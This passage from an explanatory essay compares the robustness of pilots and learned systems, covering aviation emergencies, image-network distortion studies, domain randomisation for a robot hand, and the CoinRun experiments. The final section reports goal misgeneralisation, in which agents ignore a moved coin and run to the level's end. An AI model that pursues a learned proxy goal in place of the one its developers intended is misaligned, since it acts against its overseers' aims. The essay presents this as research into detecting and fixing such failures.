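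MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) summarised the trials as showing that Sullenberger could have made it back safely, which is an easy misreading. It also quoted a filing in which Airbus called a return technically feasible but said the pilots had made the right decision. Airbus's judgement seems correct, because even pilots who knew what was coming and acted immediately missed the runway in nearly half the attempts, and a miss would have meant crashing in a city. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice".

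Runs in the same simulators also showed a problem with the aircraft's certification. Regulators had approved the A320 for ditching on the assumption that it would meet the water on a path 0.5 degrees below horizontal. Nobody had checked whether pilots could do this without engine power. In 11 of 12 usable runs, the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The captain's was 3.4. Only an Airbus test pilot came in at a shallower angle than the target, by approaching fast, levelling off just above the water and letting the aircraft slow down.

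### Startle, surprise and predictable training

Psychologists distinguish two reactions to a sudden emergency, startle and surprise. Startle is a fast bodily reflex to something abrupt and intense, such as a loud bang. It raises the heart rate, tenses the muscles and interrupts what the person was doing, usually for no more than a few seconds. People feel surprise when events contradict their understanding of the situation. Surprise can occur without startle, and it lasts until they find an explanation that fits, which is difficult under stress.

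The crew of Flight 447 probably experienced both startle and confusion. The BEA thought the flying pilot's first sharp pull on the stick was an understandable startle reaction to the autopilot disconnecting, but that startle less easily explained why he kept pulling. By then the crew faced several faults and had no explanation that connected them. The investigators note that working out afresh what is happening takes a lot of time and mental effort, and that a busy person may not notice even a loud alarm.

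Ordinary simulator training may do little to prepare pilots for unexpected emergencies, because they know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams tested this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that are standard in recurrent training: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as they are presented in training and unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies took the familiar form. When the emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot.

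The increase in variation matters as much here as the drop in quality. The learned systems that D'Amour and colleagues stress-tested showed similar variation. In both cases, the routine test gives little idea of how an individual pilot or system will respond in situations the test doesn't cover. The causes may be quite different, however. Casner and colleagues attribute the pilots' results to training that gives them plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognising when they need it.

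Landman and colleagues found a comparable effect in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty airline pilots had to recover from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. They had more trouble following the prescribed recovery when the stall surprised them. This support comes from a different laboratory, but the study again tested a small group on a single type of emergency.

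Less predictable training may prepare pilots better for emergencies they have not rehearsed. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had two groups of ten pilots practise with faults that made a largely unfamiliar aircraft model hard to control. One group met the faults in a predictable way, while the other met them in varied circumstances and with less warning. The second group took longer to identify the faults during practice, but it showed better understanding and performed better in a later surprise scenario where the pilots had to apply what they had learned. The groups did not differ significantly on control tests, which makes it less likely that one simply had calmer or more skilful pilots.

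Varied pilot training resembles simulated variation, in which engineers change a simulator's settings while a robot learns. The result is encouraging, but the surprise test drew on the same knowledge that both groups had practised, so it does not show that varied training prepares pilots for a fault unlike any in the course. The test was also held soon after practice, so it does not show how much pilots would remember several years later.

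Simulators also have limits, because they are engineered systems built on measurements. The BEA could reproduce flight 447 with the aircraft model only up to 2:10:54, three seconds after the continuous stall warning began. After that, the aircraft was outside the range covered by test-flight data. Crews can use a simulator to practise recognising an approaching stall and lowering the nose. If instructors take it much further, pilots may learn to handle an aircraft that behaves differently from the real one.

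### When to trust an expert's intuition

The captain of flight 1549 judged, without calculating anything, that he could not reach a runway. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often good. They tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and agreed on two conditions for trusting such a judgement. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen or what to do, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

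When a pilot is landing an aircraft, the view of the runway, the speed and the rate of descent reliably indicate where it will touch down, and the pilot finds out within a minute or two whether the judgement was right. Over thousands of landings, a pilot can learn to see whether the aircraft can reach a given place. This judgement does not depend much on why the engines are producing little thrust, so one would expect the skill to carry over to a glide.

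Rare events may be regular, in that an A330 always stalls for the same physical reasons, but a pilot who never meets them gets no feedback. Simulator practice can provide that feedback to the extent that its cues match the real ones. The Air France crew's airspeed exercise lacked the fault messages that dominated the actual event. During the stall, the feedback was misleading because the warning returned when the pilot did the right thing.

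Kahneman and Klein also warned that people's confidence in their intuitions is not a reliable sign that the intuitions are correct. Sullenberger told investigators he was confident he could land successfully on water, which he had never practised in the airline's simulator. He was right. His confidence deserved some trust because much of the task resembled an ordinary landing, but we cannot judge from one successful ditching how often equally confident captains would succeed.

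### What designers expected pilots to do

The ditching certification rested on an untested assumption about what pilots can do. A similar assumption had worse consequences on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the movement quickly and respond with an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the movable tail surface that sets the aircraft's pitch.

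The American safety board examined Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested the stabiliser's movement in a simulator without the sensor failure that would cause it in service, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms that such a failure sets off. The accident crews faced those alarms and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, however, a different crew, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's electric control and landed safely.

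The designers could not predict a pilot's behaviour by reading code, as they could a program's, so they had to rely on tests. Those tests left out the circumstances that made the situation confusing.

### The emergencies that end well

Investigators usually study accidents at greater length than safe landings, so anyone who judges pilots by accident reports will underestimate them. Flight 1549 does not correct this bias, because it attracted attention for being exceptional. To judge pilots fairly, we need a set of crews who faced the same problem, whatever the outcome.

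The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, studied 13 flights other than Air France 447 on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on every flight, and in one case a speed reading was invalid continuously for 3 minutes and 20 seconds. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flying limits and, apart from some deliberate descents, within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

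This is strong evidence that losing the speed readings does not usually lead to disaster. But the investigators found no sign that any crew had carried out the memorised steps of the official procedure, and four crews failed to identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. Most kept the aircraft near its cruising attitude or descended a little. With this fault, a crew could do well without a correct diagnosis as long as it did not make large changes.

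Thirteen flights is also a small sample. If the true rate of losing control were 20%, the chance of seeing no such case in 13 independent flights would be 0.8¹³, or about 5%. The sample therefore cannot rule out a rate that would be unacceptable for an airline. It was not random either, because the BEA left out several known events for lack of information. Human drivers are easier to assess because researchers can compare crashes with miles driven.

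In November 2003, on a flight outside the sample, an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM lost speed readings at 36,000 feet. The crew first reacted much as the crew of flight 447 did. Both pilots pulled back on their controls, one of them as far as the control would go, and at one point the nose was 13 degrees up. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time, unlike the crew of flight 447, they responded by pushing the nose down hard. The altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

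The BEA's human-factors group asked whether another crew would have behaved as flight 447's did. The evidence suggests that it would have in some respects. Other crews also neglected the procedure, and many doubted the stall warning. An informed observer could have predicted those weaknesses from earlier incidents, but not which crew would keep pulling up until the aircraft stalled. The pilots' hours, licences and recent simulator checks would not have identified that crew.

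## Recognising distorted pictures: people and image networks

Image recognition is one of the few fields in which people and learned systems have taken the same test on unfamiliar material, because researchers can show one blurred photograph to many people and many computer models and compare the answers. It is harder to measure how predictable pilots are, because no two airline crews face exactly the same emergency.

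### Seventeen ways to alter a photograph

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 image networks on the same pictures. The people gave 85,120 answers in total. Each person sat in a darkened room and saw a picture for a fifth of a second before a patch of visual noise replaced it. They then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or aeroplane, guessing if unsure. They had practised on 320 undistorted pictures but got no feedback on the altered ones. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

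There were 17 sets of altered pictures. Three showed objects only as sketches, photographs reduced to their edges, or black silhouettes. A fourth redrew photographs in the style of a painting. A fifth, called cue conflict, combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Each of the other twelve used one kind of change: removing the colour, changing colours to their opposites, lowering the contrast, adding noise, rotating the picture, blurring it, keeping only its fine detail, altering its underlying wave patterns (two sets) or warping it (three sets). Most of these came in several strengths.

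People did better than the networks on five of the seventeen sets: sketches, edges, silhouettes, cue conflict and blur. In all five, the fine texture of the object is missing or misleading, so an observer has to rely on its overall shape. On the other twelve sets, the better networks were more accurate than people.

The size of the training set had the largest effect on the networks' accuracy. Most had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. After this training, ResNet-50, a widely used network design, averaged 55.9% on the altered pictures. Versions that learned from 14 million and 940 million images averaged 65.4% and 67.7%. The most accurate network, Noisy Student, learned from 300 million images and scored 82.9%, well above the human average. The comparison is imperfect because the training methods also differed, but Geirhos and colleagues found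 the same effect in a statistical analysis of all 52 networks.

Adversarial training, which prepares a network for tiny changes to a picture that are designed to fool it, made networks worse at handling ordinary distortions. The stronger the training, the worse they did, and turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Training that makes a network robust to one kind of unfamiliar input can evidently make it less robust to another.

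The test also handicapped people by limiting their viewing time, so that they, like most of the networks, would have to recognise the object in a single pass. The researchers acknowledge that people might do better with more time. They also excluded from the overall scores any distortion strength at which people averaged below 20%.

### Distortions that are new to today's models

Larger training sets may help partly because they already contain similar distortions. Li and colleagues therefore built their LAION-C test from six distortions that are very rare even on the web. They replaced parts of a picture with small photographs of a similar colour (mosaic), broke it into bent vertical lines, shifted strips of it sideways (glitches), changed the brightness in a checkerboard pattern, or covered it with geometric shapes or with patches from other photographs (stickers). Nineteen students took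 the test, this time with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The network is the one that scored highest overall, an image classifier from the EVA family. GPT-4o is a 2024 vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text.

| Distortion | Best network | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
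| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitches | 70.8 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average | 67.5 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues describe the result as a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming the best people. The averages support this, but most of the network's lead comes from three distortions. On the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, it averaged about 77%, compared with 39% for the average person. On the mosaic, lines and glitches, it averaged about 58%, compared with 55%. The "best person" column combines the top scores of different people, because each student worked on only two of the distortions.

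The evidence is mixed on whether the largest models still need to have seen the right kind of picture. *Comparative Vision Science*, a summary of research at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the accuracy of models such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images, depended surprisingly little on how closely the test pictures resembled the training pictures. But when researchers controlled which kinds of picture went into the training set, such as natural photographs or sketches, the networks stayed weak on kinds they had too few examples of, even when the training set was large. A larger training set seems to help mainly because it contains more kinds of picture.

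*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) reports the newest results, for one of the alterations that people handled better in 2021. It tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 80 of the silhouettes. People had averaged 72% on these pictures, and 34 of the models did better. The silhouettes had been public for years and may have been in some models' training data, and people had seen each one only briefly, so the result is less conclusive than it looks. Still, the claim that people are better at recognising distorted objects no longer holds for most of the models tested.

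Good scores on such tests do not extend to vision in general. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 types of problem.

### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

Accuracy counts how many pictures an observer gets wrong, but somebody who has to rely on a network also needs to know which ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this called error consistency. Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. The measure, written as the Greek letter kappa, compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

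kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a network each recognise 80% of the pictures. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

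If a person and a network each get 20 of 100 pictures wrong, and their results agree on 76 (both right or both wrong), then they must both fail on 8. The person's failures therefore help somewhat to predict the network's, because the network fails on 40% of the pictures the person gets wrong, compared with 20% overall. But the other 12 of the network's 20 failures are on pictures the person recognises, so a supervisor who expected trouble only with pictures that look difficult would miss more than half of the network's errors.

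The early results were worse than this example. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found close to zero consistency between people and standard networks on edge drawings and cue-conflict pictures. The networks agreed with one another even more than people did.

Higher accuracy has not reliably made networks' errors more like people's. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, CLIP had the highest average consistency with people, 0.28. The plain ResNet-50 had 0.21, and Noisy Student, the most accurate network, had only 0.17. On the five sets of altered images where people did better, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors, but on the other twelve they did not. On LAION-C, Li and colleagues found consistency values of at most about 0.45 and concluded that newer models had gained accuracy without becoming more like people.

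Whether a kappa is low depends on how consistent people are with each other. On the silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi found an average kappa of 0.49 between pairs of people, with individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. One person's failures therefore predict another's only moderately well on average, and poorly for some pairs. For example, if two people each recognise 72% of the pictures and have a kappa of 0.49, then when one fails, the other also fails about 63% of the time.

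Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people on the silhouettes, four matched or exceeded this human average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest value. The other 30 typically reached about three quarters of the average, though some were just as accurate as the four. A buyer comparing two models by accuracy could not tell which one fails where people would expect it to.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found using the 2021 pictures that no model came close to being as consistent with people as people were with each other. This conclusion is gloomier, but the two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues tested older networks and many more distortions. When they grouped the distortions by how much each one hurt human accuracy, the models' ranking changed with difficulty. Convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet-50, resembled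 people fairly well under mild distortions, but their consistency with people fell almost to zero under severe blur or noise. A network that fails like a person on slightly damaged pictures may therefore stop doing so on badly damaged ones, where a supervisor most needs the warning.

Kappa also ignores which wrong answer an observer gave. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong category. People and models often failed on the same low-contrast pictures but gave different wrong answers. Someone might therefore predict that a network will misread a picture but not whether it will report a dog or a lorry, which matters a great deal in many applications.

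One advantage of low consistency is that a person and a network can catch some of each other's errors. Voting among several versions of a program works better when they fail independently, for the same reason. In the example above, both observers fail on the same picture only 8 times in 100. A second network may add less protection than a person would. On sketches, Geirhos and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were both trained on ImageNet. If one were used as a backup for the other, the two would tend to fail on the same pictures.

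### Misleading cues

One reason for such surprising failures is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on misleading cues such as the ink marks around skin lesions. A network could likewise learn to recognise boats by the water around them, and would then have trouble with a boat on a trailer. Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem, because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so the boats in both are on water.

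Texture is a more general shortcut. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of its experiments, image networks rely heavily on texture to classify objects, whereas people rely on shape. In most photographs, texture and shape lead to the same answer, since things with a cat's fur nearly always have a cat's shape. In the cue-conflict pictures they lead to different answers, so these pictures are very useful for finding out what a network has learned.

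Differently designed networks may also make such similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by changing either the design or the training data. On photographs repainted in the style of paintings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were trained on the same data, had a kappa of 0.56. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on repainted ones, had a kappa of only 0.09. On all five image sets, networks that shared training data made more similar errors than networks that shared a design, although the difference was small on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67).

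A shortcut can also raise accuracy on strange pictures. At the highest strength of the sticker distortion in LAION-C, the patches covered about 92% of the object. Some networks still named it correctly, and Li and colleagues think they used the background that remained visible. This helps when backgrounds are typical of the objects, as they are in this test, but it would not help with a boat on a trailer. Part of the networks' advantage over people may therefore disappear when the surroundings are unfamiliar too.

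When a network relies on a shortcut, anyone who has found the cue it uses can predict that the network will fail wherever that cue is missing or points to the wrong answer. These cues are hard to find because people tend not to notice cues they do not use themselves.

### Equal scores, different failures

Underspecification can also make networks behave unexpectedly. It occurs when several rules fit the training data equally well, so chance decides which one a network learns. Similarly, a game-playing agent may learn the wrong goal if two goals always coincide in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied many times more on pixelated ones.

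This can be true even though networks that learned from the same data are highly consistent with each other. A kappa of 0.7 still leaves many pictures on which two networks differ, and the pictures with a particular distortion may happen to include many of them. Shared shortcuts explain the networks' similarities, but because of underspecification, a developer who has tested one copy cannot assume that a retrained copy will behave the same way.

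Differences in design and training can produce even larger gaps on distorted pictures between networks that score similarly on ordinary ones. Among the networks that Li and colleagues tested, one from the BEiT family recognised 87.4% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and one from the ConvNeXt family recognised 87.6%. BEiT scored 11.8% and ConvNeXt 50.4% when geometric shapes covered the object, but BEiT scored 43.8% and ConvNeXt 23.2% when stickers covered it. Both distortions hide most of the object, and nobody could have predicted from the ordinary scores which network would do better on each.

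People are also poor at judging by eye which distortions will harm a network. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of vision-language models on 133 combinations of distortion and strength. How bad a picture looked was a weak guide to how much accuracy the models lost. A light "glass blur", which makes a picture look as if seen through textured glass, lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on one set of questions. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from enlarging pictures and from stretching them unevenly, while some distortions that looked much worse caused smaller losses.

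### Accuracy on the line

However, there is also evidence that the amount of accuracy a network loses is often quite regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested many networks both on pictures like those in their training data and on pictures from changed settings, including newly collected versions of standard photograph collections, satellite images from later years and photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. When they plotted each network's accuracy in the new setting against its ordinary accuracy, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line held across different designs, training set sizes and lengths of training.

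The line is straight only after a change of scale. Each accuracy is first converted to a *z*-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. The relationship is then:

*z*(accuracy in the new setting) = *a* × *z*(ordinary accuracy) + *b*

Suppose that *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5 for some new set of photographs. A network with 80% ordinary accuracy then has a *z*-score of 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34 on the new set, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63%. A network with 90% ordinary accuracy would score 78%, and one with 95% would score 87%. After testing a few networks on the new photographs, a developer can draw the line and use it to estimate any other network's accuracy on them from its ordinary accuracy.

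The developer needs correct answers from the new setting to draw the line, so the impossibility results of Ben-David and colleagues still apply. The line also does not show which pictures a network will get wrong. Two networks at the same point on it make the same number of errors, but possibly on different pictures.

In some settings, the points do not form a clear line. Miller and colleagues reported weaker relationships for some artificial distortions of small photographs and for images of tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported real datasets on which networks with better ordinary accuracy did worse in the new setting. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because they compared too narrow a range of models. A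 network that makes full use of a shortcut, for instance, gains accuracy where the shortcut works but loses it where the shortcut fails.

Among the networks for which Li and colleagues list LAION-C scores, those with ordinary accuracy around 77% scored about 20% on the distorted pictures, and those around 90% scored about 67%. But two networks with ordinary accuracies of 85.4% and 85.5% scored 36.4% and 47.1%. A developer may therefore be able to use ordinary accuracy to predict that a much better network will probably also do better on strange pictures, but not to choose between two similar networks.

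A related pattern appears in neuroscience, where researchers use image networks to predict how neurons in a monkey's brain will respond to a picture. According to *Evaluating how brains generalize*, an account from Harvard's engineering school, these predictions were only about 20% as good when the pictures had, for example, an unfamiliar contrast or colour. But the researchers found that a fairly simple metric gave a strong indication of how well the predictions would hold up under different changes.

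### Drifting towards a constant answer

The other regularity, which Kang and colleagues found, is that a network's outputs drift towards one constant answer as its inputs become stranger. An observer can often predict that answer, because it is the one that would give the lowest average penalty in training if the network had to give every picture the same answer.

The usual penalty for a classifier that outputs probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct category. Suppose that a share *p* of the training pictures are dogs and that the network always assigns probability *q* to "dog". Its average penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* = *p*. The best constant output therefore matches the frequencies in the training data. With 16 equally common categories, an unrecognisable picture should get about 6% for each, which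 clearly signals uncertainty. But if half the training pictures were dogs, the network's output for an unrecognisable picture would drift towards a 50% probability of "dog".

The drift is a tendency with known exceptions, one of which has been proved mathematically. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, examined networks built from a common type of unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged. They proved that multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers almost always makes such a network more confident, with the probability it assigns to one category approaching 100%. This happens because the scores for the categories eventually grow in proportion to the input, and so do the gaps between them. A photograph cannot reach this extreme because its pixels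 have a maximum brightness, but a sensor reading with no fixed upper limit might come closer.

A constant answer also fails to warn users if it comes without any sign of doubt. In another of their tests, Athreya and Malladi showed models three numbered items and asked which was the odd one out. Several small vision-language models gave the same number almost every time. A user who asked only one question would have received a definite answer and could not have known that it hardly depended on the pictures. These pictures were not distorted, and the cause may be unrelated to the drift that Kang and colleagues describe.

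The tests in this section show little about whether people or networks can tell when they can't reliably recognise a picture, because neither were allowed to decline to answer. Geirhos and colleagues told participants to guess when unsure, and Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instruction. The closest to a direct comparison is *DistortBench* (2026), in which people and 18 vision-language models had to identify the type of distortion in a picture. Individual people averaged 60.2%, a majority vote among them reached 65.7%, and the best model scored 61.9%. The best model could therefore identify distortions about as well as one person when asked, but this does not establish that it would notice them unasked and become more cautious about what the picture shows.

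## Training on simulated variations: a robot hand, a coin game and a Go program

Image networks handle unusual pictures better after training on more kinds of picture. A developer who trains a system in a simulator can create variety by changing the simulator's settings between practice runs, a technique roboticists call domain randomisation. It can prepare a system for some conditions that nobody simulated exactly, but it has worked much less well against opponents who search for situations the training left out.

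### How the method works

A robot that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than a physical machine can easily provide, so engineers often train it in a simulator. But no simulator matches the real machine exactly. If every practice run has the same friction and weights, the robot may learn movements that work only with those values.

To prevent this, the engineers list the settings that might differ in reality, such as the friction of a surface, the weight of an object or the delay between a command and the movement, and choose a range for each. At the start of every practice run, or episode, the simulator draws new values from these ranges. The engineers train a single policy, the learned rule that turns sensor readings into movements, across all these variations. The policy does not receive the drawn values as input, so it must either produce movements that work for many values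 or infer the values from how the object behaves. The engineers then run the policy on the real machine without further training. If the ranges were wide enough, the real machine behaves like another of the simulated variations.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the AI company OpenAI used this method to teach a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. A learned network estimated the cube's position from three camera pictures, and a learned policy moved the fingers. Both were trained only in simulation. The policy earned 5 points for each completed step and lost 20 for dropping the cube, with smaller rewards for getting closer to the next step. Its training amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

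OpenAI had spent months adjusting the ranges by hand in an earlier project, so the researchers automated the process. Their algorithm started from a single version of the simulator, based on measurements of the real hand, and widened each range as the policy improved. If gravity currently varies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, for example, the algorithm sets it to exactly 12 in some episodes and draws all the other settings as usual. After enough of these episodes, it averages the policy's results. It raises the limit of 12 a little if the average is above an upper threshold, and lowers it if the average is below a lower threshold. The algorithm adjusts both ends of every range in this way.

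By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams and its width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. Policies also learned faster when the ranges widened gradually than when they were wide from the start. The wider the ranges were at the start, the longer training took.

Akkaya and colleagues measured how much variation a policy had met by averaging the logarithms of the widths of all *d* ranges:

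breadth = (1/*d*) × [ln(width of range 1) + ln(width of range 2) + … + ln(width of range *d*)]

Doubling every width adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the breadth. The best cube policy trained with a breadth of 0.479, compared with at most −0.569 for a policy trained on ranges that people had chosen. The difference of at least 1.048 means that the automatic ranges were typically at least about 2.9 times as wide (*e*^1.048 ≈ 2.9).

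### From the simulator to the real hand

The researchers compared training methods on a simpler task, turning a plain block to one requested position after another. An attempt ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or took too long. The table shows the average number of successes per attempt, over 500 attempts in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

| Training | Breadth | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
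| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges chosen by people | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger training | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The scores in simulation did not predict that the first policy would do much worse than the second on the real hand. The simulated test used the ranges chosen by people, so it resembled the first policy's training, and a good score showed only that the policy could handle those variations. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks.

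The researchers tested the Rubik's cube policies on a fixed sequence of 43 steps, of which 26 turned a face and 17 flipped the whole cube. The best policy completed at least half the sequence in six of ten attempts and all of it in two. The policy trained on ranges chosen by people averaged 1.8 steps. Even the best policy needed a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When it used cameras for this too, it completed half the sequence in two attempts and never finished.

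With only ten attempts, the 20% success rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. Even a hand that succeeded at each step about 96% of the time would complete 43 steps in a row only about one time in five. The hand dates from 2019, so these figures are not a guide to what robots can do in 2026. The comparison between narrow and wide ranges is more informative, because the two policies in the upper rows of the table differed only in the variations they practised on.

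Variation made an even larger difference to the camera network. Without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real pictures. Random guessing would be off by about 127 degrees on average, so training had taught the network nothing useful about the orientation of a real cube. With variation, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real pictures.

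A policy that transfers successfully to a robot can also do worse when the robot changes. A policy from OpenAI's earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes with the block. When the researchers reran it after modifying the hand and its surroundings, it averaged 4.0, a drop they presume these changes caused. No one could have told from the original score that the earlier ranges suited just one version of one robot.

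### Disturbances that nobody simulated

The researchers also disturbed the hand in ways it had not practised. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. In each case, the policy still managed several turns and flips. The researchers did not count successes and failures, so these tests do not show how often the policy succeeded or how much worse it did than usual.

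Some of these disturbances resembled variations used in training. A glove changes the friction and shape of the fingers, and training had varied both. Training also included disturbances generated by networks with random parameters, which stood in for physical effects the simulator left out. A poke from a toy giraffe may affect the cube much as some of those disturbances did. Tying fingers together seems further from anything in training, because it removes movements the policy normally relies on.

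The policy's memory may explain how it coped. Across 10,000 simulated attempts, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average, but later ones took about 4. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, flips became slower again and then recovered. From the contents of the memory, the researchers could tell with more than 80% accuracy whether a cube was larger or smaller than average, but they could predict its mass little better than chance. Because the policy was trained on so many versions of the cube and the hand, it had apparently learned to work out which version it was dealing with.

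This also helped the policy cope with damage. When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through a simulated attempt, the policy failed much more often at first and then gradually improved, though it never did as well as with an intact hand. It adjusted its movements but had no way to stop and report that something was wrong, so it did not show recognised unfamiliarity in the sense used here. Like the pilots who trained with varied faults, it coped with surprises related to what it had practised.

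### The coin at the end of the level

Variation can also determine what goal a system learns. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many different ones as they like.

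Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them for something other than what training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues argue that it might be more dangerous than the more familiar failure, in which an agent in a new setting gets stuck or dies, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incapable one.

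An agent that runs past a coin may still touch it by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. Without the baseline, the first figure could be mistaken for evidence that the agent was aiming for the coin and often failing to reach it.

It was also unclear what the agents had learned to pursue instead, because a level ends with a wall as well as a coin. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent ran straight through and kept going right. But the agent also has a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the agent uses these estimates to improve during training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching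 the wall, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference to them.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

A rough calculation shows why such a small share can matter. If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that runs to the end and an agent that seeks the coin earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither. Suppose the coin lies elsewhere in 2% of levels, and an agent running to the end touches 55.5% of these coins in passing. It misses the reward in 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.9%, of levels. This loss is small, but it recurs throughout training, and running past the coin brings no extra reward to offset it.

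### Variation has to include the right thing

The original agents had trained on levels with different layouts and obstacles. This taught them to move through unfamiliar levels, but it could not teach them to seek the coin, because the coin was always at the end. To fix this, someone first had to notice that "go to the coin" and "go to the end" were different goals that happened to coincide. Langosco and colleagues knew this and designed the experiment around it. A developer who had not thought of it would have seen an agent that did very well on every new level generated in the usual way.

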